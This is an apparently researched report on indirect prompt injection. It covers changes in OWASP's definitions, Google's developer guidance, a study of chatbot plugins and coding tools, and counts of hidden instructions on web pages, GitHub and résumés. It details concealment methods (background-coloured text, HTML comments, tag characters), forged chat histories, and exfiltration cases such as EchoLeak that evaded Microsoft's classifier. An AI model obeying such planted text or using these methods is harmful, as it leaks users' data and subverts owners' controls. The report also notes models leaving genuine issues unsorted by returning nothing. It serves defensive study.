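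OWASP's first list (2023) defined prompt injection as an attacker manipulating a model through crafted inputs, either directly or through external sources such as websites and files. It warned that an injection can work even if a person can't see or read it, as long as the model parses it. Four of its five common examples involved text planted on a web page or in a résumé, and the other involved a malicious user prompting the model directly. Its first recommendation was to limit what the model could reach in other systems, and its third was to label external content and keep it separate from the user's prompt.

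The next edition, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, opens differently, defining the vulnerability as one that occurs when "user prompts" change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Read alone, that sentence implies that the attacker is the user. The rest of the entry covers indirect injection through websites and files, repeats the warning about imperceptible text, and adds one about instructions hidden in images. It also gives nine scenarios, at least four of which depend on text from a third party.

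The order of the advice changed too. The 2025 list of measures starts with writing tighter instructions in the system prompt, followed by setting a fixed output format and filtering inputs and outputs. Separating external content is sixth out of seven. OWASP does not present the list as a ranking, but a developer with little time will probably start with the first item, which only changes the text given to the model.

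OWASP's 2026 edition drops the reference to user prompts. According to Respan, OWASP now defines prompt injection as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. That input may be the user's text, retrieved content, tool output, an image, a recording, stored memory or the model's own intermediate reasoning. This definition is much closer to how attacks on agents work, and it gives developers a list of places to check.

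It is harder to tell how the new edition covers invisible characters. Respan reports that the input need not be human-readable or visible in the rendered interface. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a security training company, names tag characters and zero-width characters under the prompt injection entry, but it mixes summary with its own teaching, so that wording may not be OWASP's. TechFeed (2026), a Japanese news aggregator, lists Unicode bypasses among the entry's main risks. The 2023 and 2025 entries warned about text people cannot see but did not mention Unicode, so developers have to work out for themselves that some of this text is made of invisible characters rather than hidden by styling.

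New wording also takes time to reach people. OWASP (2026) dates the edition 3 August 2026. Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, reports that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries on 5 and 12 August, with a notice that no newer version existed. Developers of agents, such as a mail summariser that can also send mail, now need a second document as well. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that this list covers a model used as a component, while a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers a model that acts through tools.

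### Why a top-ranked risk has so few recorded incidents

OWASP based three-quarters of its 2026 ranking on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which it could classify 6,639. Practitioners put prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

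OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean exploits end up in a public database. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working. The count can't support that, because a planted instruction that succeeds unnoticed also produces no report, and nobody can write one if the application keeps no record of what its model read. By contrast, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) cites Microsoft's Security Response Center as calling indirect injection one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. The difference may arise because Microsoft sees reports about its own products that never reach the databases OWASP used.

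The vote is therefore better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often attacks succeed. It also does not separate direct from indirect injection.

### Google's advice to Android developers

Google's Android developer site has a page that shows how other guidance reuses OWASP's wording. *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* begins with a section headed as OWASP's description of the risk. Its first paragraph opens by describing a user who manipulates a model through specially crafted input, and adds that attackers often put the adversarial text in a user's prompt. The next paragraph distinguishes direct from indirect injection.

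The practical advice follows a similar order. Google first tells developers to give the model a clear role and validate its output. It then tells them to wrap user input in delimiters (markers that show where a block of text starts and ends) and to escape any delimiters that appear in the input, so that the text cannot close its own block. Google covers outside data later, under a heading about limiting the AI's power. It says developers should clearly label user-generated content, web data and shared files as untrusted, and suggests putting a web page between delimiters and instructing the model to ignore any commands inside them.

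Delimiters and warnings only partly separate untrusted text from instructions. Google spells out the escaping step in its example for the user's message but does not repeat it in the one for the web page, which a stranger is more likely to have written. A developer who copied both examples exactly would handle the user's message more carefully than the web page.

The page has no advice on invisible characters. Its delimiters would enclose any that appear in the text, and its escaping step handles only the characters that make up the delimiters.

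Google's strongest recommendations limit what an instruction can do, whether the user typed it or someone planted it in other text. If an app has permission to read the user's contacts, Google advises against giving the model the whole list and suggests a tool that can find a single contact by name. It also recommends asking the user to confirm before the app sends a message, makes a purchase or changes settings. A developer who follows this advice while believing that users are the only attackers would still end up with a safer app than the page's first paragraph might suggest.

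### Seventeen chatbot plugins

Many people who put a chatbot on a website never read such guidance because they buy the chatbot ready-made. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) examined 17 plugins that connect a site to a commercial model. Seven were for WordPress, the most common system for building websites, and ten worked on any site. The study excluded enterprise services such as Zendesk and Intercom, which the researchers considered less vulnerable, so the results describe the cheaper end of the market.

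To see how widely people used the plugins, the team searched for traces of them in the code of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. It found traces on 10,417 websites in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive. The researchers visited 200 of these sites and found a chatbot that answered on 125.

They then installed every plugin on their own test site, filled the site with product pages and observed what each plugin sent. Fifteen of the 17 could automatically scrape a website and use its text to answer questions. None of the 15 distinguished text written by the site's owner, such as a product description, from text written by strangers, such as a customer review. The scrapers mostly stripped out the HTML and kept the visible text. That may remove some text hidden by markup, but it does not in itself remove invisible characters.

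Only one plugin gave the scraped text the role meant for tool results, which carries the least authority. Seven inserted it as a system message, which carries the most, four as the assistant's own words, and three as the user's. Based on the counts for each plugin, the seven that used the system role were installed on roughly 12,900 of the 17,474 sites, or about 74%, mainly because they included the two most popular plugins. Not every one of those sites will have had the scraper switched on, but where it was on, a stranger's review could reach the model under the same label as the shop's own instructions.

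The evidence for those labels is uneven. Kaya and colleagues could read the roles for the WordPress plugins in the logs of their own OpenAI account. For nearly all the commercial ones, they had to ask the chatbot which role a passage had come from. For five products, they repeated the question and took the majority answer. They say this method gave the right answer in their tests as long as the model cooperated.

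To find out whether real shops were exposed, the team randomly picked 100 e-commerce sites with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Forty-one let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. Without planting any content, the researchers asked each of those 36 chatbots up to five questions about particular reviews. Thirteen gave details that could only have come from the reviews, which is 13% of all the shops sampled and more than a third of those that displayed reviews. With a sample of 100, the true share among shops using this plugin could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. The count also misses any chatbot that had read the reviews but refused to discuss customers.

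Kaya and colleagues ran controlled experiments, using settings copied from real sites, to test whether a chatbot that can quote a review would also obey instructions in it. When the plugin broke the boundaries between roles, injected text got the chatbot to do unrelated work, such as writing code, in 25% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 25% when the boundaries held. Strictly worded system prompts could block these unrelated tasks but gave limited protection when the injected text targeted the chatbot's tools. The system prompt's wording is the easiest setting for a shop owner to change, and it comes first in OWASP's 2025 advice.

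These products also guarded the typed prompt poorly. Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, stored the conversation history in the visitor's browser and accepted it back without checking it. A visitor could rewrite earlier messages and, in seven of the eight, add system messages. Forging the history made the chatbots three to eight times more likely to do something unintended. If the plugin makers had concentrated on hostile users, they would probably have found this flaw.

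The plugins' dashboards do favour the typed prompt, though. Of the 15 plugins that scrape content, 13 show the owner only what the visitor typed and what the chatbot answered, not the passages it retrieved. If a planted review changed an answer, the owner would see an ordinary question followed by a strange reply, and would most likely blame the model. Interviews could only suggest that developers overlook indirect injection because they never see it, but these 13 plugins do keep it out of the owner's view.

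### Seven tools for programmers

Coding tools are a harder test of default protections because they routinely read files written by strangers and can run commands. Huang and colleagues compared seven applications that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol. They collected published reports of each application's vulnerabilities and defences, then ran their own tests by planting instructions in places such as tool descriptions and intercepting the calls that followed. They rated an application low-risk if it kept system, user and tool text separate, required human approval before acting, and limited how many tool calls the model could chain unsupervised.

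| Application | Treatment of outside text | Check before it acts | Risk, as rated by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Keeps user instructions, retrieved content and tool output apart; classifiers scan incoming data | Permission for tool calls | Low to medium |
| Claude Code | Displays the model's reasoning, so that a user may notice an odd request | Shows commands first; warns about risky ones | Low to medium |
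| Gemini CLI | Sanitises input; layered defences against indirect injection | Confirmation of commands | Medium |
| Cursor | Can take in hidden files from a repository as context | Approval of terminal commands by default | Medium to high |
| Continue | Reuses tool output as context; written guardrails in the prompt | Approval, which settings can make automatic | Medium to high |
| Cline | Takes in large amounts of context; written guardrails in the prompt | Approval, which settings can make automatic | High |
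| Langflow | Weak or absent separation of roles; users can add filtering steps | Validates and isolates components | Low to high |

Of this group, Claude Desktop separates trusted from untrusted text most clearly, and Langflow, a visual builder for LLM applications, least clearly. Langflow's rating ranges from low to high because it depends heavily on what the user builds. Huang and colleagues' tests also found strong guardrails in Claude Desktop, but found Cursor highly susceptible to several kinds of poisoned tools.

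The ratings call for some caution because they are judgements, based partly on other people's reports about versions that have since been replaced, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Cursor 1.3. Huang and colleagues rate Claude Desktop low to medium because it rarely acts by itself and asks the user to confirm most dangerous steps. They also list several of its extensions through which a web page could have run code or leaked data.

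Much of the default protection in the table therefore depends on the programmer paying attention. Huang and colleagues doubt that this attention lasts. In Cursor, a user who has approved many harmless edits in a row may approve the next batch without reading it, even if it includes a bad command. Claude Code displays its reasoning, but this helps only if the user is watching it.

The table is also evidence that some products screen more than what the user types. Anthropic's classifiers scan incoming data before it reaches the model, and Google has added defences specifically against indirect injection. Both companies build their own models, and researchers have publicly broken their tools. Makers of small chatbot plugins do less model building and have had their tools publicly broken less often, and their defaults were much worse.

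### What a separate detector sees

A developer whose tools do not scan outside text can add a detector. Huang and colleagues mention three products: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields, which detects prompt injection in real time; Llama Guard 3, which classifies a model's inputs and responses; and LLM Guard, which scans prompts and outputs. The distinction between input and output is clear in a chatbot but ambiguous in an agent, where a web page returned by a search tool is both output from the tool and input to the model.

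As in the invoice example, what a detector catches depends on where the developer calls it. One call at the start is enough to screen the user's message, but screening tool results requires a call after every search, file and email. Each call adds delay and may reject something harmless.

Langflow works with Rebuff, a tool for detecting injections, and supports a step that cleans text before the model reads it. Users have to add that step themselves and place it after retrieval, and a flow without it will still run.

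### Do defaults point developers at the typed prompt?

There is some evidence that guidance and products focus on user input by default. The OWASP entry that was current from late 2024 until August 2026 opened with user prompts, and Google's Android page opens with a user as the attacker. Most of the chatbot dashboards show what visitors type but not what the model retrieved.

But plenty of guidance starts with untrusted content rather than with what the user types. David C defines prompt injection by the presence of untrusted content in the prompt, without singling out the user. SC Media's *When AI goes off-script*, written for security staff, opens with a job applicant whose résumé contains an invisible instruction. HackerDNA tells its students to list everything that enters the context, mark whatever an outsider can write to, and test indirect injection before attacking the chat box. It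 says jailbreaks typed into the chat are the least valuable findings, though they make the best screenshots.

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a Portland State University course that also teaches the indirect attack. Students first build applications and then break some. In one exercise, they receive an agent with two tools, one that searches a set of documents and one that runs commands on the computer. When the agent is asked an ordinary question, a poisoned document causes it to run a command. Students can see that the attack works because nothing cleans the text returned by the search and nothing checks the input to the command tool. In an earlier exercise, they repair a database agent that has too much power by replacing its general tool with one that can run only a single fixed query. Graduates of this course would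 probably know that attacks don't come only from users, but it is unclear how many developers take a course like it.

It is also unclear whether the wording of a definition changes what anyone builds. The independent developers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed learned mostly from informal sources, so few of them may have seen OWASP's 2025 wording. Nobody seems to have compared developers who read one edition with those who read another. The interviews also can't show whether OWASP influenced developers or the reverse, because OWASP compiles its list from practitioners' views and may have picked up their habit of thinking about users first.

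Model vendors had provided a safer, low-authority role for outside text, but developers had to choose it, and 14 of the 15 plugins in the plugin study that scraped websites used something else. Kaya and colleagues take this as a sign that the plugins' makers understood little about LLM security. Convenience may explain some of it, because a program that adds passages to the prompt before the model has called any tool has no obvious tool result to label, and pasting the passages into the system message works.

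A plugin maker's choice applies to everyone who installs the plugin. After Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw, the maker of the most popular plugin, which was on about 7,600 sites by April 2025, fixed it. The second most popular plugin began logging a warning but remained vulnerable. The maker of the first plugin could protect shops that use it from planted reviews in a similar way, by separating customers' text from the shop's own and giving the customers' text the lowest authority. Shop owners would not need to know what prompt injection is.

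## Hidden instructions counted on web pages, GitHub and résumés

Three studies published in 2026, one each of the public web, GitHub and résumés, counted text that people cannot easily see but that AI systems receive. The rates range from about ten in a million web addresses to one in a hundred résumés, but the studies counted different things, and much of what they found was not an attack.

### Fifteen thousand instances on the web

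In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and validated 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive, supplied 12,075 of these, or about ten per million addresses. The team found further instances through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. They present their count as a minimum because the search misses injections that use other wording.

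About 78% of these instructions were in a site's own content, and 20% were in content hosted on a third-party platform. Only 1.4%, or a little over 200 instances, were in comments and other user contributions. That small share is somewhat reassuring for the shops in the plugin study, but a phrase search would miss a planted review that made its request in ordinary, polite English.

Many of the instances are copies. After Khodayari and colleagues removed differences such as punctuation and numbers, the strings fell into 363 templates, and 54 of those accounted for 95% of all instances. The most common template appeared 3,504 times. They suggest that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting the common templates. This would work well on the instances they collected, but their search was more likely to find familiar wording, so injections in general are probably less repetitive than this sample.

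The largest group, with 8,894 instances, was meant to disrupt any AI system that read the page, mostly by asking it to produce nonsense. In 4,093 instances, the text told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and in 3,096 it was meant to make bots reveal themselves. A group of 1,521 promoted a product, page or person, including 48 that promoted a job candidate. Only 13 instances were meant to extract secrets. An instance can belong to more than one group. The researchers classify requests for nonsense as offensive, but a site owner who uses one to spoil a scraper's data may well consider it self-defence.

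Google reported a similar mixture in April 2026, after its threat analysts searched Common Crawl for known phrases, had a model classify the matches and checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, advice to AI summarisers, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

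### Where the web pages hid them

Khodayari and colleagues recorded where each instruction was located. If an instruction was in an ordinary page element, such as a paragraph, they also loaded the page to check whether a browser displayed the instruction.

| Location of the instruction | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers (information a server sends ahead of the page) | 7,887 | 51% |
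| Structured data (descriptions written for search engines and other programs) | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata, such as text for link previews | 221 | 1% |
| Page elements that hid the text from readers | 2,703 | 18% |
| Page elements that showed the text | 236 | 2% |
| Page elements that had gone or would not load by January 2026 | 1,669 | 11% |

The first four rows make up 70% of the total, and browsers do not display any of them as part of the page. When the instruction was in a page element and still present, it was hidden in 92% of cases. The most common method was a text colour close to the background colour (2,397 instances), followed by covering the text with another element (1,860), placing it outside the visible window (1,802), shrinking the letters (1,358) and shrinking the element that held them (851). Many pages combined several methods.

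Some of this text may be visible to people. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below the level that web accessibility guidelines recommend for comfortable reading, but people can still make out some text below that level. Readers may also be able to reach some of the text outside the window by scrolling.

The table does not include invisible characters because the study's search did not cover them. A search for phrases in ordinary letters cannot match a sentence spelled in tag characters, and it can miss other encodings. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes one scam page with 24 injection attempts, some encoded. The web count also leaves out most text in other languages, instructions inside images, and pages that a site shows only to AI agents.

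### How often models obeyed the web pages

To test whether these instructions work, the team randomly chose 100 distinct ones, took a page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the page. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The team read all the responses.

| Form of the page | Attack success rate | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
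| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page after a browser had rendered it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the instruction in 8% of the plain-text trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between the HTML and plain-text results to the markup. HTML includes the comment tags or styling that mark a sentence as hidden. Plain text removes those signs, so the sentence looks like part of the article.

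Errors complicate this explanation, because HTML and raw responses are long and some models ran out of room before producing a summary. But leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, well below the rate for plain text. The snapshots are better evidence because they rarely caused errors, although a snapshot of the rendered page may omit some of the hidden text.

The 3.9% success rate for plain text may also be too low. Extracting a page's text discards the headers and usually the comments, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the model in that form, and the rate among those that did would be higher.

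The two closed-source models flagged the injected instruction in 25.1% of trials, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six trials, a model flagged the instruction but still followed it, so a warning in the reply doesn't show that the model ignored the instruction.

These trials measured how often models followed the instructions when writing a summary, not whether this caused harm. Many of the instructions asked for gibberish, which a user would notice at once. None of the models had tools, so the results don't show how often a web page could make an agent send an email or run a command.

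### Counting on GitHub by concealment

GitHub hosts software projects, where users can file issues (bug reports or requests), propose code changes through pull requests, and comment on both. Many projects now run agents that sort new issues or review pull requests, so a stranger's text can reach a model that has access to the project. GitHub stores HTML comments in these texts but doesn't display them, so a maintainer's agent can read text in a bug report that the maintainer doesn't see.

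Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* These included every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest, including the comments, came from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025.

The researchers first used the web study's method, searching a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases. Filtering left 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms. Some were ordinary English that matched by chance, and many came from people discussing or testing prompt injection, which programmers often do. So the researchers searched for concealed text instead of specific phrases, which also let them find instructions in any language.

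About 4.9 million items, or 3.4%, still contained HTML comments after the researchers removed the markers that common bots leave. A fast model flagged 34,448 of these items as possible injections, and a stronger model kept 13,141. Of those, 60% contained only text from the project's own forms. GitHub copies a form, including any hidden guidance, into each new issue or pull request, so the person filling it in appears to have hidden the text. The researchers removed these copies by comparing every item with past versions of the project's forms, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They kept 2,281, or 16 per million of all items.

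The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but hand review found that only 32 of those labels were right. The reviewers also found 11 attacks among items the model had put in a different category. Nobody reviewed the millions of items that the fast model had passed, so the number of attacks it missed is unknown.

### Mostly projects talking to their own agents

Two-thirds of the findings (1,519) were messages from projects to their own agents or to the software that runs them. In one project, several agents look for work at the same time. To claim an issue, an agent posts a hidden comment, waits a few seconds and checks whether another agent claimed it first. The hidden comments let the agents coordinate without cluttering the page for human readers.

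Another 374 findings were instructions that steered what an AI system wrote, including 43 that asked a reviewing agent to write in Japanese. A further 345 were defensive. Many of these told contributors' agents to leave part of a form for a human or to say which AI tool they were.

That leaves 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nakibly and Babo define an attack as hidden text meant to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests. The same sentence can therefore be an attack if an outsider writes it and a setting if the project's owner does. Nineteen of the attacks were meant to steal secrets such as access tokens, sixteen to get the agent to do some other job for the attacker, and eight to fake its verdict on an issue or pull request.

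Some of the attackers had prepared. Twenty-four of the 43 attacks addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, and nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker must have found in the project's published configuration. Nineteen attacks were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. But one account posted 11 of the attacks, all on one day and in its own repositories, asking visiting agents to follow the account and promote its projects. Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to test whether an attack works. The number of independent, hostile attackers may therefore be well below 43.

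Between June and September, the overall rate of findings rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, even though attacks fell from 15, including the 11 from one account, to 4. Projects' messages to their own agents grew about fivefold over the same period.

The friendly messages also create a risk, because anyone who can comment can type the same marker. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attack that copied a project's real marker, and they did not check whether the programs that read these markers verify who wrote them.

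When the researchers looked again in November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it.

### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks offline on five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack addressed and had four mock tools, which recorded its requests without carrying them out. Each model received every item twice, once as GitHub stores it and once without the HTML comments. An attack counted as successful only if the model took the requested action when the hidden text was present but not when it was removed.

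One small, fast model carried out eight of the attacks (19%) in whole or in part, and the other four models carried out none. Seven of the eight involved sorting new issues. Developers are likely to choose a small, fast model for that job because the agent runs on every new issue.

The test used only 43 attacks, so the small model's true rate of following attacks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%, and a model that followed none could still have a true rate of several per cent. Each model also gave only one response per item, so the test would miss an attack that needed several steps or tries.

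Two of the four models that carried out no attacks often returned no answer, in 16 and 22 of the 43 cases. This protects the project's secrets but leaves the issue unsorted, which does some harm when the bug report is genuine. In a few cases these models still gave no answer after the researchers had removed the hidden comment, so the comment was not always the cause.

### What removing HTML comments breaks

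No model carried out an attack once the HTML comments were removed. The design almost guaranteed this result. The researchers had searched issues, pull requests and comments only for HTML comments, so removing those removed every attack in the set. The test shows that the filter works on instructions hidden this way, but it did not cover instructions in visible text or in invisible characters.

GitHub already uses such a filter for its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent does not receive text entered as an HTML comment in an issue or pull request comment. GitHub also withholds all comments by people who lack permission to change the repository, which would stop many visible instructions too.

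If all projects removed every HTML comment, they would lose about 52 harmless or useful messages for each attack in this count. A reviewing agent would no longer get the instruction on which language to use. An agent looking for work might not see that another had claimed the issue. A contributor's agent would miss the line telling it to leave the testing section to a human, a safeguard some projects include so that a person vouches for the tests.

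The damage depends partly on where the filter runs. In 533 of the 1,519 messages that projects sent to their own agents, a conventional program reads the marker before or alongside the model. Those programs should keep working if the filter removes comments only from the text sent to the model. In the other 986, the model itself reads the marker, so the project would have to move the message elsewhere.

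Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering hidden text by author, so that an agent receives it from the project's members and bots but not from outsiders. Members and bots wrote about 97% of the projects' messages to their own agents, and outsiders wrote 30 of the 43 attacks. The other 13 attacks came from the repository owner's account, including the 11 that tried to recruit visiting agents. The filter therefore suits a maintainer's agent working in the maintainer's own repository. A developer who sends an agent to work in somebody else's repository should treat the owner as an outsider too.

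The researchers prefer that permission be granted through a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label on the issue. A project could then remove hidden comments without losing its approvals, and people could see what had been approved.

### One instruction in invisible characters

The GitHub study looked for invisible characters only in README files, which introduce a repository to visitors. The researchers searched the READMEs of the two million most popular repositories for these characters, HTML comments, text hidden by styling and text in the background colour. They found hidden text aimed at AI systems in 107 repositories, 105 of which had it in HTML comments.

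The researchers found invisible characters in 1,777 READMEs (0.09%) and decoded them all by hand. Nearly all were legitimate, such as those used in emoji and in Persian and Arabic spelling, or accidental, such as leftovers from copying and pasting. A few were demonstrations by security researchers. Only one was an instruction to agents that might read the file, written in tag characters, to praise a particular contributor's work. A further search of 250,000 newly created repositories found no injections in invisible characters.

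Nakibly and Babo conclude that invisible characters play "a negligible role in the wild". The evidence supports this for READMEs, but not for GitHub as a whole. Project maintainers write READMEs, and only four of the two million contained an attack of any kind. Outsiders attack through issues, which contained 39 of the 43 attacks, but the study did not check issues for invisible characters. If more platforms start removing HTML comments, attackers may change their methods, and repeating this count would not detect the change.

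### Hidden text in résumés

The evidence on résumés comes from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,682 résumés with personal details removed. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from employers' applicant databases and went back to 2019.

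The researchers built two detectors for text that a program can extract but a person cannot see. The first uses fixed rules to find letters that are tiny, close to the background colour or barely visible on the rendered page. A model then judges whether any suspicious passage looks like deliberate manipulation. In the second, a model compares images of the pages with the extracted text and identifies what appears only in the text. The second was more precise, but would have cost about $2,680 for the whole collection, compared with $20 for the first, so the researchers used the first for the full count.

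They checked the detectors on 62,029 résumés that both had processed:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as hidden manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

They estimate from these checks that 86.1% of the first detector's flags are correct. That detector flagged 2,030 résumés in the full collection: 1.19% of those from the matching system and 0.91% of those from the databases.

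Some of the flags are wrong, and correcting for them lowers the overall rate to about 0.9%, so the reported figure is not quite the conservative lower bound that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call it. The true rate could also be much higher. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no missed cases, but that is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, which in a pool this large would mean more missed cases than flagged ones. "About 1%" is reasonable as a rough estimate.

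More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no hidden instructions. Their hidden text listed skills, copied phrases from the job advertisement, or claimed experience the visible résumé did not mention. The researchers call this data injection and count it as prompt injection. If only planted instructions count, the reported percentages work out to roughly 140 cases, or one résumé in 1,400.

Applicants were hiding keywords before LLM screening became common. In the databases, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Hidden keywords can mislead an LLM without giving it a command, so a detector that looks for commands will usually miss them. Two of the three general-purpose detectors the researchers tried caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés in a test set.

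The study had no records of hiring decisions, so it cannot show whether the hidden text helped anyone. *ResumeShield* (2026), a set of tests for résumé screening, addresses this by counting an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome.

### What to deal with first

Text hidden by markup and styling is the first thing to handle in an application that reads web pages, HTML email or uploaded documents. It accounts for about three-quarters of the web instances outside HTTP headers, all but one of the README findings, and most of the résumé count. The safest simple approach is to build the model's input from what a person would see. Stripping the HTML tags is a poor substitute, because the resulting plain text had the highest attack success rate in the web trials.

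Removing undisplayed elements doesn't remove invisible characters, so they need a separate step. The counts give little reason to spend weeks on that step, but they don't justify skipping it, because neither the web study nor the main part of the GitHub study included a search for invisible characters.

Hidden text is a weak sign of an attack. On GitHub, there was about one known attack for every 114,000 items with hidden text, so people would soon ignore a tool that raised an alarm each time. Removing hidden text without an alert makes more sense, with exceptions for authors the project has chosen to trust. An alarm is more useful for résumés, because applicants have few good reasons to hide their qualifications, and a recruiter can compare the flagged passage with the page.

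None of the three counts is good evidence about private email. Common Crawl doesn't contain it, and an attacker who wants a particular company's documents has no reason to post the instruction in public. The attacker needs only one message to reach the right mail assistant, so the company can learn almost nothing about its own risk from a rate of ten per million web pages. The GitHub attacks are probably a better guide to what such a message would look like, since several of the attackers had studied the agent they were targeting.

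## Reported attacks and how companies responded

Counts of public pages are weak evidence of what reaches a company's inbox, so most evidence on private email comes from individual cases. Some are demonstrations, in which a researcher attacks a product to prove it has a flaw. Others are attempts that a security firm caught in real mail or on real websites. These attempts show malicious intent, but they don't establish that the attack worked. Confirmed losses of money or data to an attacker are much harder to find.

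### The Copilot link that carried data out

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, told Microsoft about part of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2024 and reported the full attack in February. Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's work email and documents. In Rehberger's account, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, the attack began with an instruction in an email or shared document. Copilot followed the instruction and used its tools without asking the user. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*, Copilot searched for more emails and documents, and the attack then used invisible characters to put sensitive information into a link. The link looked ordinary to the user, but clicking it sent the information to the attacker's server.

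This attack used invisible characters to carry data out of the application, not to deliver the instruction. The characters first appeared in Copilot's reply, so filtering them from incoming email would have made no difference.

The attack still needed the user to click a link, which came from the user's own assistant. Soroko, a security specialist quoted by SC Media, advised people to be careful with links in documents and emails, especially from unknown senders. That is sensible advice for ordinary phishing, but it doesn't cover links from an assistant. Microsoft patched the flaw, but Rehberger said it was unclear exactly how, so other developers had no fix to copy.

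This attack was a demonstration, but OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, calls it "realized". Counting such entries as thefts will overstate the total.

### EchoLeak

A year later, Aim Labs, part of the AI security firm Aim Security, attacked the same product with one email and no click from the user. It named the attack EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack exploited the way Copilot retrieves material to answer questions. Once Copilot retrieved the attacker's email, anything else in the context could go to the attacker, with nothing suspicious for the user to notice or refuse.

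Microsoft had defenses on this route, but *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded the company's classifier for injected instructions and got around a measure that redacts links. Unlike the detector in the invoice example, Microsoft's classifier was meant for this kind of attack.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, recognised a pattern from a dozen earlier products. Each product combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An assistant that searches company email needs the first two to do its job, so the developer's most practical option is usually to block it from sending data out.

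Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to know, but outsiders cannot check its statement. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was in wide use, but the only people known to have exploited the flaw were the researchers who found it.

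### Should Google fix invisible characters in Gemini?

Microsoft treated both Copilot reports as flaws in its own product, but Google took a different view of a 2025 report about its assistant, Gemini. Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail had found that Gemini read tag characters in emails and calendar entries. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which Markopoulos wrote as vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation with a normal title, such as "Meeting", and more text in invisible characters. The user sees only the normal title, but Gemini receives all the text and may pass the attacker's version on to the user.

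Google declined to treat this attack on Gemini as a security bug. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes its view that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by tricking a person. Google added that a fix would not protect users any better. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* concludes that Google's decision makes the problem the end user's responsibility.

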